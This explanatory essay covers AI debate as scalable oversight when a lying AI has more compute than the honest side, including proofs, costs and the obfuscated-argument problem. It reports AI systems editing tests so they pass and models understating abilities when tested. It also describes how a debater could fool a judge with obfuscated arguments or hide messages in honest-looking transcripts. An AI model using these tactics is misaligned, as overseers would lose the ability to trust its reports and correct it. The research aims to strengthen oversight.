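# Overseeing an AI adversary that has far more compute than the honest side

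## What it means for the honest side to have less compute

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not do, and often could not check, without help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two definitions in use. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as training AI models well with limited human oversight, so the difficulty is mostly that oversight is scarce. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, which makes the supervisor's ability the main concern.

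*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project, making many small decisions along the way. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics about different subgroups, pick the most surprising one and write it up as if that had been the question from the start. The finished paper might show no trace of this, and even an expert would find the whole output very hard to judge directly. The worry is realistic because AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass.

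Theorists in this field mostly set the system's motives aside. They assume it is an adversary that will do whatever gives a false answer the best chance of acceptance, and ask what the overseer can still guarantee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) names two common ways to help a weaker overseer, which are to give it more computing power (compute) or to have several highly capable systems debate one another. It warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems, and that nobody has verified the alignment of the AIs that do the overseeing. Giving the overseer more compute also helps only if somebody has it to give, and the adversary may have far more.

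### Why the checker tends to have the smaller budget

An organisation may have the staff and tools to oversee its AI systems and still not use them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists financial cost and negligence among the causes.

Checking is also supposed to take little compute. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI trained an AI code reviewer because AI systems were producing more code than people could read carefully (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). They tested the reviewer with a budget that was a small fraction of the tokens the code-writing model had used. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and a common measure of how much compute it uses.) They reasoned that writing a correct change takes a broad search, while finding a fault in it usually takes a few well-aimed checks. That is sensible for honest mistakes,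 but less obviously true when the writer uses part of its larger budget to hide the fault.

Safety can also be a reason to use a small checker. A commenter on *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* argues that overseer models can have far fewer parameters than the systems they watch, and are therefore less likely to behave in strange and unforeseen ways. So the most trustworthy overseer may well be the one with the least compute. How much compute a checker needs relative to the system it checks is an open question, and *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation calling for research on that ratio.

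### Four gaps in compute

"The honest side has less compute" can describe several arrangements, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

The most familiar compute gap is between the judge and the debaters. The judge is the trusted party who decides which answer to accept, either a person or a model weak enough that people are willing to rely on it. The debaters are AIs that argue before the judge. For example, the judge might be a lawyer with one hour to rule on a contract that two AI systems have analysed for a day. Oversight research assumes this gap, since a judge who could redo the debaters' work would not need them.

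When two AIs debate, there can also be a compute gap between the honest debater and the dishonest one. The honest side consists of the judge and whichever AI defends the correct answer, so the judge gets less help if that AI is weak. The mathematics of a debate protocol can depend directly on the size of this gap. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that one recent protocol works only if one debater has more compute than the other by a certain factor.

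An evaluator, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, usually has no opposing AI to help it. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post about the release of Anthropic's model of that name, raised the possibility that an evaluator with shallow access would miss abilities that users, with much more time and better techniques, would later find. This could happen even if the model isn't trying to hide its abilities. Bengio and colleagues add that models can now often detect when they are being tested, and may then understate what they can do.

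The last gap can be in training compute, which goes into making a model, or in inference compute, which goes into running it for one answer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it skills such as solving problems and writing code. Training compute used to be a fair proxy for ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of it when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and more training compute consistently meant a stronger model. The link has since weakened as developers rely more on other methods, such as training on AI-generated data. A checker with less training compute can also have more inference compute, as when a small model gets an hour per question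 and its large opponent gets a minute.

The theory counts the steps that each party runs, which is closest to inference compute. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think this measure leaves out much of what matters, because an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts about the world that it has learned and people have not. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The general problem is extremely hard to compute, and AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned what sort of proteins nature produces. An overseer could run as many steps as such a system and still lack that knowledge.

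### Running time and the two guarantees

Debate research takes its proofs from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the computation a task requires grows with the size of its input. The input's size, $n$, might be the number of binary digits in a number. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, and in exponential time if that number grows like $2^n$.

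On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, a task of size $n = 100$ takes a thousandth of a second if it needs $n^3$ steps and about 40 trillion years if it needs $2^n$. Adding one to $n$ doubles $2^n$ but hardly changes $n^3$. Theorists therefore treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", though some polynomial-time tasks still take too long to run.

Much of what people want from AI depends on human judgement, for which nobody has a formula. Theorists model that judgement as an oracle, a source that answers single questions in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. In an example from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a researcher asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. The oracle answers whether a given study has such flaws. The AI predicts what a human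 expert would answer, and the judge can ask an actual expert. Asking an expert is slow and expensive, so a good protocol does it very few times.

A protocol is a set of rules for the exchange between the AIs and the judge, and a useful one has two guarantees. Completeness means that the judge accepts a correct claim if someone defends it honestly, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that the judge rejects a false claim, whatever the liar does. For example, there are 25 prime numbers below 100, so a debater who says 25 and defends it properly wins, and one who says 26 loses. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows both guarantees to be probabilistic. The judge accepts correct claims with a probability above one half and false ones with a probability below it, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors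 rarer.

When a proof guarantees both properties, the terms to look for are how much compute the honest side must use and how much the liar may use. Two protocols can both be "sound" and still differ completely in these amounts.

### The 2018 debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each AI has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on a claim, which Irving and his colleagues call empirical, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

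"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both sides choose their moves well, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

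To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a judge that is any polynomial-time procedure. Alone, this judge can decide only the problems in the class P, those solvable in polynomial time. If one AI may hand the judge a piece of evidence, the judge can decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once somebody has found them. With a second AI to reply, Alice wins if she can find a statement $x$ such that the judge still agrees with her after every possible reply $y$ from Bob. In symbols, where $q$ is the question and $H$ the judge's verdict:

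$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1.$$

Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time. This is the main theorem, and it assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move.

Counting primes shows how this works. Finding the exact number of primes with up to $n$ binary digits is in PSPACE, since a machine can go through all $2^n$ candidates while storing little more than a running total. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, one too many. She must also say how many lie in each half. She correctly says 15 up to 50, so she must claim 11 above 50, where there are only 10. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it again, and Bob again points to the part with the false count.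 After Bob has made six choices, Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge checks 91, finds that it is 7 times 13, and rules for Bob. For numbers of $n$ binary digits, the game takes about $n$ rounds, and the judge only has to add and subtract, then test a single number at the end.

The judge has very little to compute, but Bob must know the true counts to tell which half contains the lie, and finding those counts is the original exponential problem. The theorem assumes he can do this. Irving and colleagues write, "We allow our ML models arbitrary computational power," but they call the result an analogy and do not expect practical learning systems to solve all of PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues go further and doubt that any physical machine, however advanced, will solve even the worst cases in NP.

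The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited compute, so it guarantees nothing when their compute is limited or when one has more than the other. Irving and colleagues note that if one debater, Alice, is too strong, she may be able to lie in ways that the other, Bob, cannot refute. Their remedy is to have the same trained model play both parts, which equalises training compute. This does not by itself stop one copy from getting more time to think, and it does not help someone whose opponent is a model they did not train.

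Debate remains largely a research proposal. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier AI developer using such oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's code reviewer is in daily use, but it is a single AI commenting on another AI's work, with no formal guarantee.

### A rich liar, or an unaffordable task

Once compute is limited, the same game can go two very different ways.

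Suppose Alice, who is lying, and Bob, who is honest, argue about the number of primes up to one million. An ordinary laptop can count all 78,498 in moments, so Bob knows every count he needs. Alice may have a data centre, but extra compute can't change how many primes are in each half of the range. In this situation the liar has more compute than the task needs, and the honest side can still do the task. It is hard to see how the surplus would help her against a judge who only does arithmetic, but she could use it to search for the wording most likely to mislead a human judge. Doubly-efficient debate fits this situation, since the honest debater needs little more compute than the task itself and the judge needs far less.

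Suppose instead that the limit is $2^{200}$. Bob can test about a trillion numbers, roughly $2^{40}$, and has no quicker method, while Alice can count everything. She overstates the total by one. At every split she picks a half at random, hides the extra prime there and reports the other half truthfully. Bob cannot tell which half is false, so he has to guess 160 times in a row before the range is small enough for him to count. His chance of guessing right every time is about one in $10^{48}$. The judge follows the rules correctly and still rules for Alice. Bob has too little compute for the honest side's task, and narrowing Alice's lead would help him only if it also let him find the true counts.

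The dishonest side does not always need much compute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes debates in which a dishonest strategy that takes little compute forces the honest opponent to solve an intractable problem to win. The dishonest side does this with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side has enough compute to locate.

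Which of the two situations applies also depends on the judge. An AI may solve a problem quickly using rules of thumb learned from an enormous amount of training data, in steps that no person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the same computation may be far longer when rewritten as a transcript in steps small enough for people to judge. If the length is squared, a million steps become a trillion. An honest debater could then have enough compute to find the answer but not enough to write out the computation in a form that a human judge can check.

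## Proofs that an honest debater can beat an unlimited liar when every step is written out

The 2018 debate theorem works only if the honest debater has unlimited compute. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped that requirement with doubly-efficient debate, a model in which an honest debater with limited compute has to beat a dishonest one with unlimited compute.

Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. The honest strategies, $A$ for Alice and $B$ for Bob, run within a fixed time. Write $A'$ and $B'$ for any other strategies, however long they take to compute. The judge must then satisfy

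$$\Pr[\text{judge accepts} \mid A, B'] \ge c \quad \text{for every } B', \text{ if the answer is yes,}$$

$$\Pr[\text{judge accepts} \mid A', B] \le s \quad \text{for every } A', \text{ if the answer is no,}$$

where $c > \tfrac{1}{2} > s$. These are completeness and soundness again, with the budgets filled in. A protocol is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time, the judge's time grows at most in proportion to the size of the question, and the judge puts few questions to the oracle.

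Irving and his colleagues had treated whether lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question. Under this definition, one can answer it for a given protocol with a proof.

### Finding one false step

Suppose that everyone agrees on a program for answering the question. The program is a list of instructions, and some of them call for human judgement. Running it takes $T$ steps, and each question to the oracle counts as one step. The simplest protocol has three moves:

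1. Alice writes out a transcript with the result of every step, ending in her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on, asking the oracle at most one question. If the step is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

If Alice is honest, every step passes the check, whichever one Bob names. If she is lying, her transcript ends in the wrong answer, so it must differ from the true one somewhere. Bob runs the program himself and compares the two transcripts to find the first step where they differ. All the earlier steps match, so Alice's step does not follow from them, and the judge can see that it is wrong.

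Extra compute doesn't help either debater lie successfully. A dishonest Alice could spend a year choosing which of a million lines to falsify, and Bob would still find the false line in one pass. A dishonest Bob would gain nothing from studying an honest transcript for just as long, because it contains no false steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater always wins on every problem that such a program can decide. If the program takes $T$ steps, the honest debater's work is $O(T \log T)$, meaning that it grows no faster than $T \log T$ up to a constant factor. The judge takes $O(\ell \log T)$ time, where $\ell$ is the length of an oracle question, and asks a constant number of these questions, $O(1)$. The factor of $\log T$ arises because keeping track of a position among $T$ steps takes about $\log_2 T$ bits. For a million steps that is 20 bits, so each honest debater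 does roughly 20 million basic operations and the judge asks one question.

The theorem relies on a rule called cross-examination, which lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript and lets all parties question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another. Such copies are easy to create with language models by running the same model again without the earlier messages.

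Another version, similar to the prime-counting game, has no cross-examination. Alice states what the program's memory should contain halfway through, Bob picks the half he says is false, and they repeat this on that half until a single step is left. The honest debaters do about as much work as before, but the judge has to read whole memory states, so the judge's time grows with the program's memory use.

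Many tasks require a solution but don't come with a program for finding it. For these, Alice first proposes a solution, called a witness, and the two debaters then debate whether a checking program would accept it. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn, without saying how to find out. The witness would be a research plan with a justification for each part, and the program would check the justifications and then carry out the plan.

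The guarantee for this version doesn't count the work of finding the witness, which an honest Alice has to do and an honest Bob doesn't, because he only checks what Alice offers. If an honest Alice doesn't have enough compute for the search, she loses even though a witness exists.

### How little the judge has to read

The count of oracle questions leaves out the judge's reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count every bit the judge looks at, in the question or the transcript. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of these bits that always suffices.

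Their basic protocol is again to name one false step. The program is now a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, then the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with $m$ gates this takes

$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

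No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads $k$ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can look at fewer than $2^k$ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, those positions must include all $n$ bits, so $k$ must be at least $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide efficiently. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one false gate in it. The judge needs to read only $O(\log n)$ bits. The paper gives around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, but that is the minimum. The formula above gives 43 bits if the judge's verdict would take a circuit of $n^2$ gates.

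These results bound the judge's work but not the debaters'. When the whole task is a circuit, an honest debater only has to evaluate it, which may be feasible. In the general theorem, as in 2018, the debaters must play perfectly in games that could take exponential time to work out. The model also has no oracle for human judgement, and *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open whether the small count still holds with limited debaters or with questions about human values.

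### When people disagree

People often disagree about matters of judgement, and the same person may answer differently from day to day. To allow for this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give each oracle question a probability of being answered yes. The correct answer to the whole question is yes if the program, run with these random human answers, outputs yes more than two thirds of the time, and no if it outputs yes less than one third of the time.

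Naming one false step is no longer enough. There is no single true transcript for Bob to compare with, and Alice could pick the convenient answer at every step where people might say either. The protocol therefore takes that choice away from her. It goes through the program's steps one at a time:

1. Alice reports $\hat{p}$, the probability that this step comes out as a yes, given what has happened so far.
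2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part. If the result is at most $\hat{p}$, the step is a yes.
3. Bob may stop the debate and dispute $\hat{p}$. The judge then puts the question to the oracle many times. Bob wins if the share of yes answers is too far from $\hat{p}$, and Alice wins if it is close enough.

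If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

In the second move, suppose Alice has reported 0.75 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.55. They add up to 1.17, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.17, which is below 0.75, so the step is a yes. One honest party is enough to keep the coin fair, because if either number is truly random, the result is too, whatever the other number is.

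In the caffeine example, the researcher's plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. The AI then combines the remaining studies statistically. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and reports a probability of three quarters that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters about that one study. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

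Small errors can still add up. If Alice shifts each of a million reports by a tiny amount, no single report looks wrong, but together they may change the verdict. The theorem therefore covers only programs that do not react too strongly to small changes in human answers. Let $M^{O}(x)$ be the output of the program $M$ on question $x$ with the oracle $O$, where 1 stands for yes. The program is $K$-Lipschitz at $O$ if, for every other oracle $O'$,

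$$\sup_x \left| \Pr[M^{O}(x)=1] - \Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1] \right| < K \, \sup_z \left| \Pr[O(z)=1] - \Pr[O'(z)=1] \right|.$$

So if each oracle question's chance of a yes changes by at most one percentage point, the program's chance of a yes changes by less than $K$ points.

The value of $K$ varies widely between programs. A program that approves a contract only if people approve each of its 1,000 clauses has a $K$ of 1,000. If each clause's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance falls to 37%. A program that takes a majority vote on 1,000 studies, each of which people would approve with 90% probability, has a $K$ below 2.5, because the outcome barely changes until that probability falls to about one half.

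For a $K$-Lipschitz program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs $O(K^2 T \log T)$ time, and the judge needs $O(K^2 + \ell \log T)$ time and $O(K^2)$ oracle questions. The judge accepts correct claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens that gap. The dishonest debater may again have unlimited compute.

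*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* uses the proof language Lean to check the core of this proof by computer. It covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries each party makes, but not the other resources the protocol uses. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the underlying paper "just a baby step".

### A constant of twenty million

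The number of oracle questions does not grow with the length of the program, but it can still be enormous. The protocol sets $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$. When Bob disputes a report, the judge draws

$$r = 192\, d^2 \log 100$$

samples from the oracle, where the logarithm is the natural one. For $K = 1$ this gives $d = 150$ and $r = 192 \times 22{,}500 \times 4.605$, or about 20 million.

In the caffeine debate, that means the judge would need 20 million human answers about whether one study has a clear flaw. At a minute each, they would take one person more than 160 years of full-time work. The number is so large because Alice loses if the sampled share differs from her report by $1/(4d)$, which is 1/600, so a report of 75% has to be right to within about a sixth of a percentage point.

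The required number of answers is high partly because the proof's bound is loose. Ordinary sampling formulas give about two million answers for the same precision. The number also grows with the square of $K$, so the contract program with a $K$ of 1,000 would need a million times as many answers.

The judge could instead run the program and ask a person at every step that needs judgement. That takes at most $T$ questions and gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time. With the paper's constants and $K = 1$, a disputed debate saves human effort only if the program would otherwise need more than 20 million human answers. The judge has to ask so many questions in a debate only because people disagree, and when human answers are fixed, the judge asks one question.

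### Debaters who have to predict people

The model gives honest debaters the oracle's answers whenever they want them. Real debaters would have to predict those answers extremely accurately. If an honest Alice predicts people's answers with 99.99% accuracy in the simple protocol, a transcript of a million steps that all need human judgement will contain about 100 wrong entries. Bob wins if he finds just one of them, even if it has no effect on her conclusion. With more compute he can search more of the transcript, so the liar's extra compute becomes useful again once the honest side makes mistakes.

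Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming AI systems are more accurate than they really are. They leave open whether a similar theorem holds for debaters whose predictions are only approximately right.

Accuracy matters even more after training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose training the debaters by having them play against each other, with human raters deciding disputes. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, but no person takes part. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, so a false step that Bob fails to recognise goes unchallenged.

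It is also uncertain whether training would produce honest debaters. The proofs show that a debater with the right answer can expect a higher payoff by playing honestly than its opponent can get by any means, which gives training a goal but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### Judges who are wrong in the same direction

The theorems guarantee the answer that the program would give if people answered all its questions. When most people get a question wrong, an honest debater has to predict their mistake to win. Asking more people only measures the mistake more precisely. In slides on the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as a problem for the future, since debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

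Some evidence suggests that this would matter in practice. In *Confirmation bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested what happens when a judge starts with a false belief, and reports results for AI judges under seven protocols with several judges each. Judges given a correct belief gained 4.0 to 7.9 percentage points of accuracy from the debate, while judges given a false one lost 1.7 to 12.6 points. Only 4 of the 14 statistical tests remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size.

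Safety research may be especially exposed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that much of it consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A summary of the same work, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten caffeine studies that use the same faulty exam are hardly better than one, but a judge who looks at them one at a time may never notice the shared flaw.

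Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob picks up to that fraction of the questions. Whenever the judge asks one of them, Bob may replace the human answer with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited compute, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

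It is hard to say which set of questions $\varepsilon$ should be a fraction of. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that are almost all in that 1%. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, doubted that anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without a source of correct answers. He also worried that Bob could overwrite every answer relevant to the debate. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of a million possible questions, Bob is allowed to rewrite 10,000 answers, while the caffeine review might depend on only 40.

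Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes estimate the error rate better. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", because it sets the value by what is practical rather than what is safe. The remedy also brings back the assumption that debaters are unlimited. Irving thinks something similar may hold for limited debaters, but he isn't confident.

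### Winning honestly and still steering the judge

Even when the verdict is correct, the winning debater can choose which true arguments to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) introduces a debater who wins truthfully while pursuing a second aim. In its example, Alice might prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

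They then build such a debater into the protocol for noisy human answers. At each step, Alice makes an honest estimate, then adds a small amount $\Delta$ to signal one hypothesis or subtracts $\Delta$ to signal the opposite. An honest Bob has to tolerate small deviations because his own estimates are noisy. If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the program's chance of outputting yes. The information about the hypothesis in the transcript grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ until it levels off.

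For $K = 1$, that limit on $\Delta$ is 1/2400, so a signal of this size needs on the order of six million steps to be clearly detectable. The proof also assumes that every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%. A human judge would be unlikely to notice such a signal, though another AI that analysed the transcript might. Holland and colleagues measure only how much information is present, whether or not anyone notices it. Their theorem therefore shows that an honest debate can carry a hidden message, but not how far the choice of evidence about a bridge would sway a person.

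As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues let Bob also object that Alice's reports have drifted in one direction over the last $W$ steps. The judge then samples the oracle for all those steps and checks the average error. A debater who shifts her reports by $1/(d\sqrt{W})$ or more wins with probability at most 1/150. A debater who makes no such shift still wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is correct.

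To catch shifts of $1/(16d)$, the check needs $W = 256$, and for $K = 1$ the judge would need about 11 billion oracle samples instead of 20 million. The check would still miss smaller shifts, as well as larger ones that alternate between up and down in a pattern the reader knows, because the alternating shifts cancel out in the average.

A zero-knowledge proof, a stronger notion from cryptography, convinces the judge that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) finds that adding a second debater makes short checks possible, but not this kind of privacy.

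### The price of a full transcript

These theorems don't depend on the ratio between the two debaters' compute budgets. They protect the honest side against any liar if it has enough compute to produce the transcript, but offer no guarantee otherwise, even when the liar has the same budget.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Doubly-efficient debate partly answers this objection because it does not need the debaters to have equal compute. It still needs one debater to play the honest strategy, since a second dishonest AI would not help the judge.

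The size of $T$ is harder to determine, because $T$ is the length of the human-judgeable transcript, not of the AI's own computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church–Turing thesis to address the concern that some AI reasoning has no such transcript. The thesis is the widely held view that a standard computer can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, so if the thesis holds, a human-judgeable version of the AI's reasoning should exist and be at most polynomially longer.

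An amount of computation polynomial in $T$ can still be far too much. If the only way to justify a learned rule of thumb checkably is to go through all the examples behind it, $T$ could be comparable to the size of the model's training dataset.

The 2018 protocol avoided this difficulty because its unlimited debaters could argue about exponentially long transcripts without writing them down. Doubly-efficient debate does not allow this, so Li and colleagues describe it as solving a more limited class of problems. Debaters could save work by starting from the AI's short argument and writing out in full only the disputed part, but only if at least one of them can tell which part is false.

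## Arguments whose flaw is too costly to find

Suppose an AI reaches its answer in 1,000 steps, and justifying any one of them to a person takes another 1,000. The full human-judgeable transcript has a million steps, and in doubly-efficient debate the honest debater has to produce all of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a natural shortcut:

1. Alice writes out only the AI's own 1,000 steps.
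2. Bob names one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 smaller ones that a person can follow.
4. Bob names one of those, and the judge checks it.

This method, called recursive debate, lets Alice write 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four levels, she would write 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

The shortcut fails because Bob may not be able to tell which step to name. Alice's first 1,000 steps may be claims that neither debater can check without expanding them. If exactly one is false, Bob has to expand them one by one to find it, which again takes a million steps.

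### A number with no visible factors

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and illustrated it with a number $N$, the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to recover the two primes from $N$.

Showing that $N$ is not prime is still easy. If $N$ were an odd prime, dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ would leave a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test is a more reliable version of this idea and runs in polynomial time.

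Alice claims that $N$ is prime. She divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt{N}$ into $q$ intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that $N$ is composite and that one of the interval claims is false. To say which one, he would need to know roughly where the smaller of $N$'s two prime factors lies. If he could keep answering that question for narrower and narrower intervals, he could factor $N$.

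So Bob picks an interval at random. Alice splits it into $q$ smaller ones and again denies that any of them contains a factor. Suppose $q$ is 10 and she draws the boundaries so that all the intervals look equally likely to contain one. After 20 rounds, the chance that Bob's interval contains a factor is one in $10^{20}$, and the interval is still far too large to search. When the debate reaches a single candidate, the judge divides $N$ by it, finds that it is not a factor, and rules for Alice.

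Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she needs no more compute than Bob. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise says that the opponent can do no better than guess at random. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, including that a debate gives nearly the same result as expanding the whole argument. It names obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail.

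The judge shouldn't reject an argument just because an opponent is sure it contains a flaw, since a liar can say the same about an honest argument. When Bob offers a proof that the primality test works, Alice can reply that it must contain an error somewhere, although she can't say where. The two cases look almost the same to the judge, because every step that anyone checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. A judge who rejected both would keep soundness but lose completeness.

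Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so a failure to find a factor proves little, while an error in a short proof should be easier to find. They were more worried about arguments in ordinary language, where that difference is harder to explain.

### Debates between people about physics

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles. The questions were about physics problems, such as ones involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They chose judges who did well on a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but couldn't answer the questions alone.

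Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made a vague statement early on and later gave it whatever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the rules let the opponent question the speaker's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Barnes and Christiano found no such fix for obfuscated arguments.

They give a general recipe for building one. To defend a false answer $F$, choose a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and make two claims:

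- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, because $F$ is false. If $A$ is false, the first claim is false and the second holds trivially. Anyone who is unsure about $A$ can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, using a new statement each time. There are then four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million claims, and still only one is false.

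As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The honest arguments also grew long, and two had about 30 claims each before they were half written out. On the individual claims at the end, the debaters' probabilities differed by no more than about 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They published examples rather than success rates, so their work shows that people can use the strategy but not how often it wins.

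An honest expert's knowledge may also be hard to use in a debate. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may be 90% sure of an answer but unable to argue for it in steps a layperson can check. If she does write such an argument, it may be so unlike her own reasoning that her experience doesn't help her find an error in it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only what the honest debater has enough compute to verify. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time procedure can check with the help of random choices. Debaters with enough compute to check every step might as well write out the whole argument for a program to check. The judge can still trust a larger argument if it is robust, meaning it stays correct unless it contains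 many flaws.

### Testing the liar on planted problems

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a defence in which Bob tests whether Alice could know what she claims to know. In the factoring debate, he multiplies two large primes of his own and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate. If the copy denies that the product has a factor in an interval where Bob knows there is one, he has shown that Alice's denials can't be trusted.

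This works only if Bob can make problems that come with a known answer and look exactly like the real ones. He can't do this for some problems, such as the puzzle behind some digital currencies, in which a computer searches for an input that makes a scrambling function produce a particular kind of output. It is computationally hard to make such a puzzle with a known solution that still looks like a typical one.

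Alice's copy could also answer "I don't know". The judge would need some assurance that the planted problem is as hard as the real one before holding that answer against her. A reply under the post admits that nobody knew how to state this requirement usefully, and announces a different protocol.

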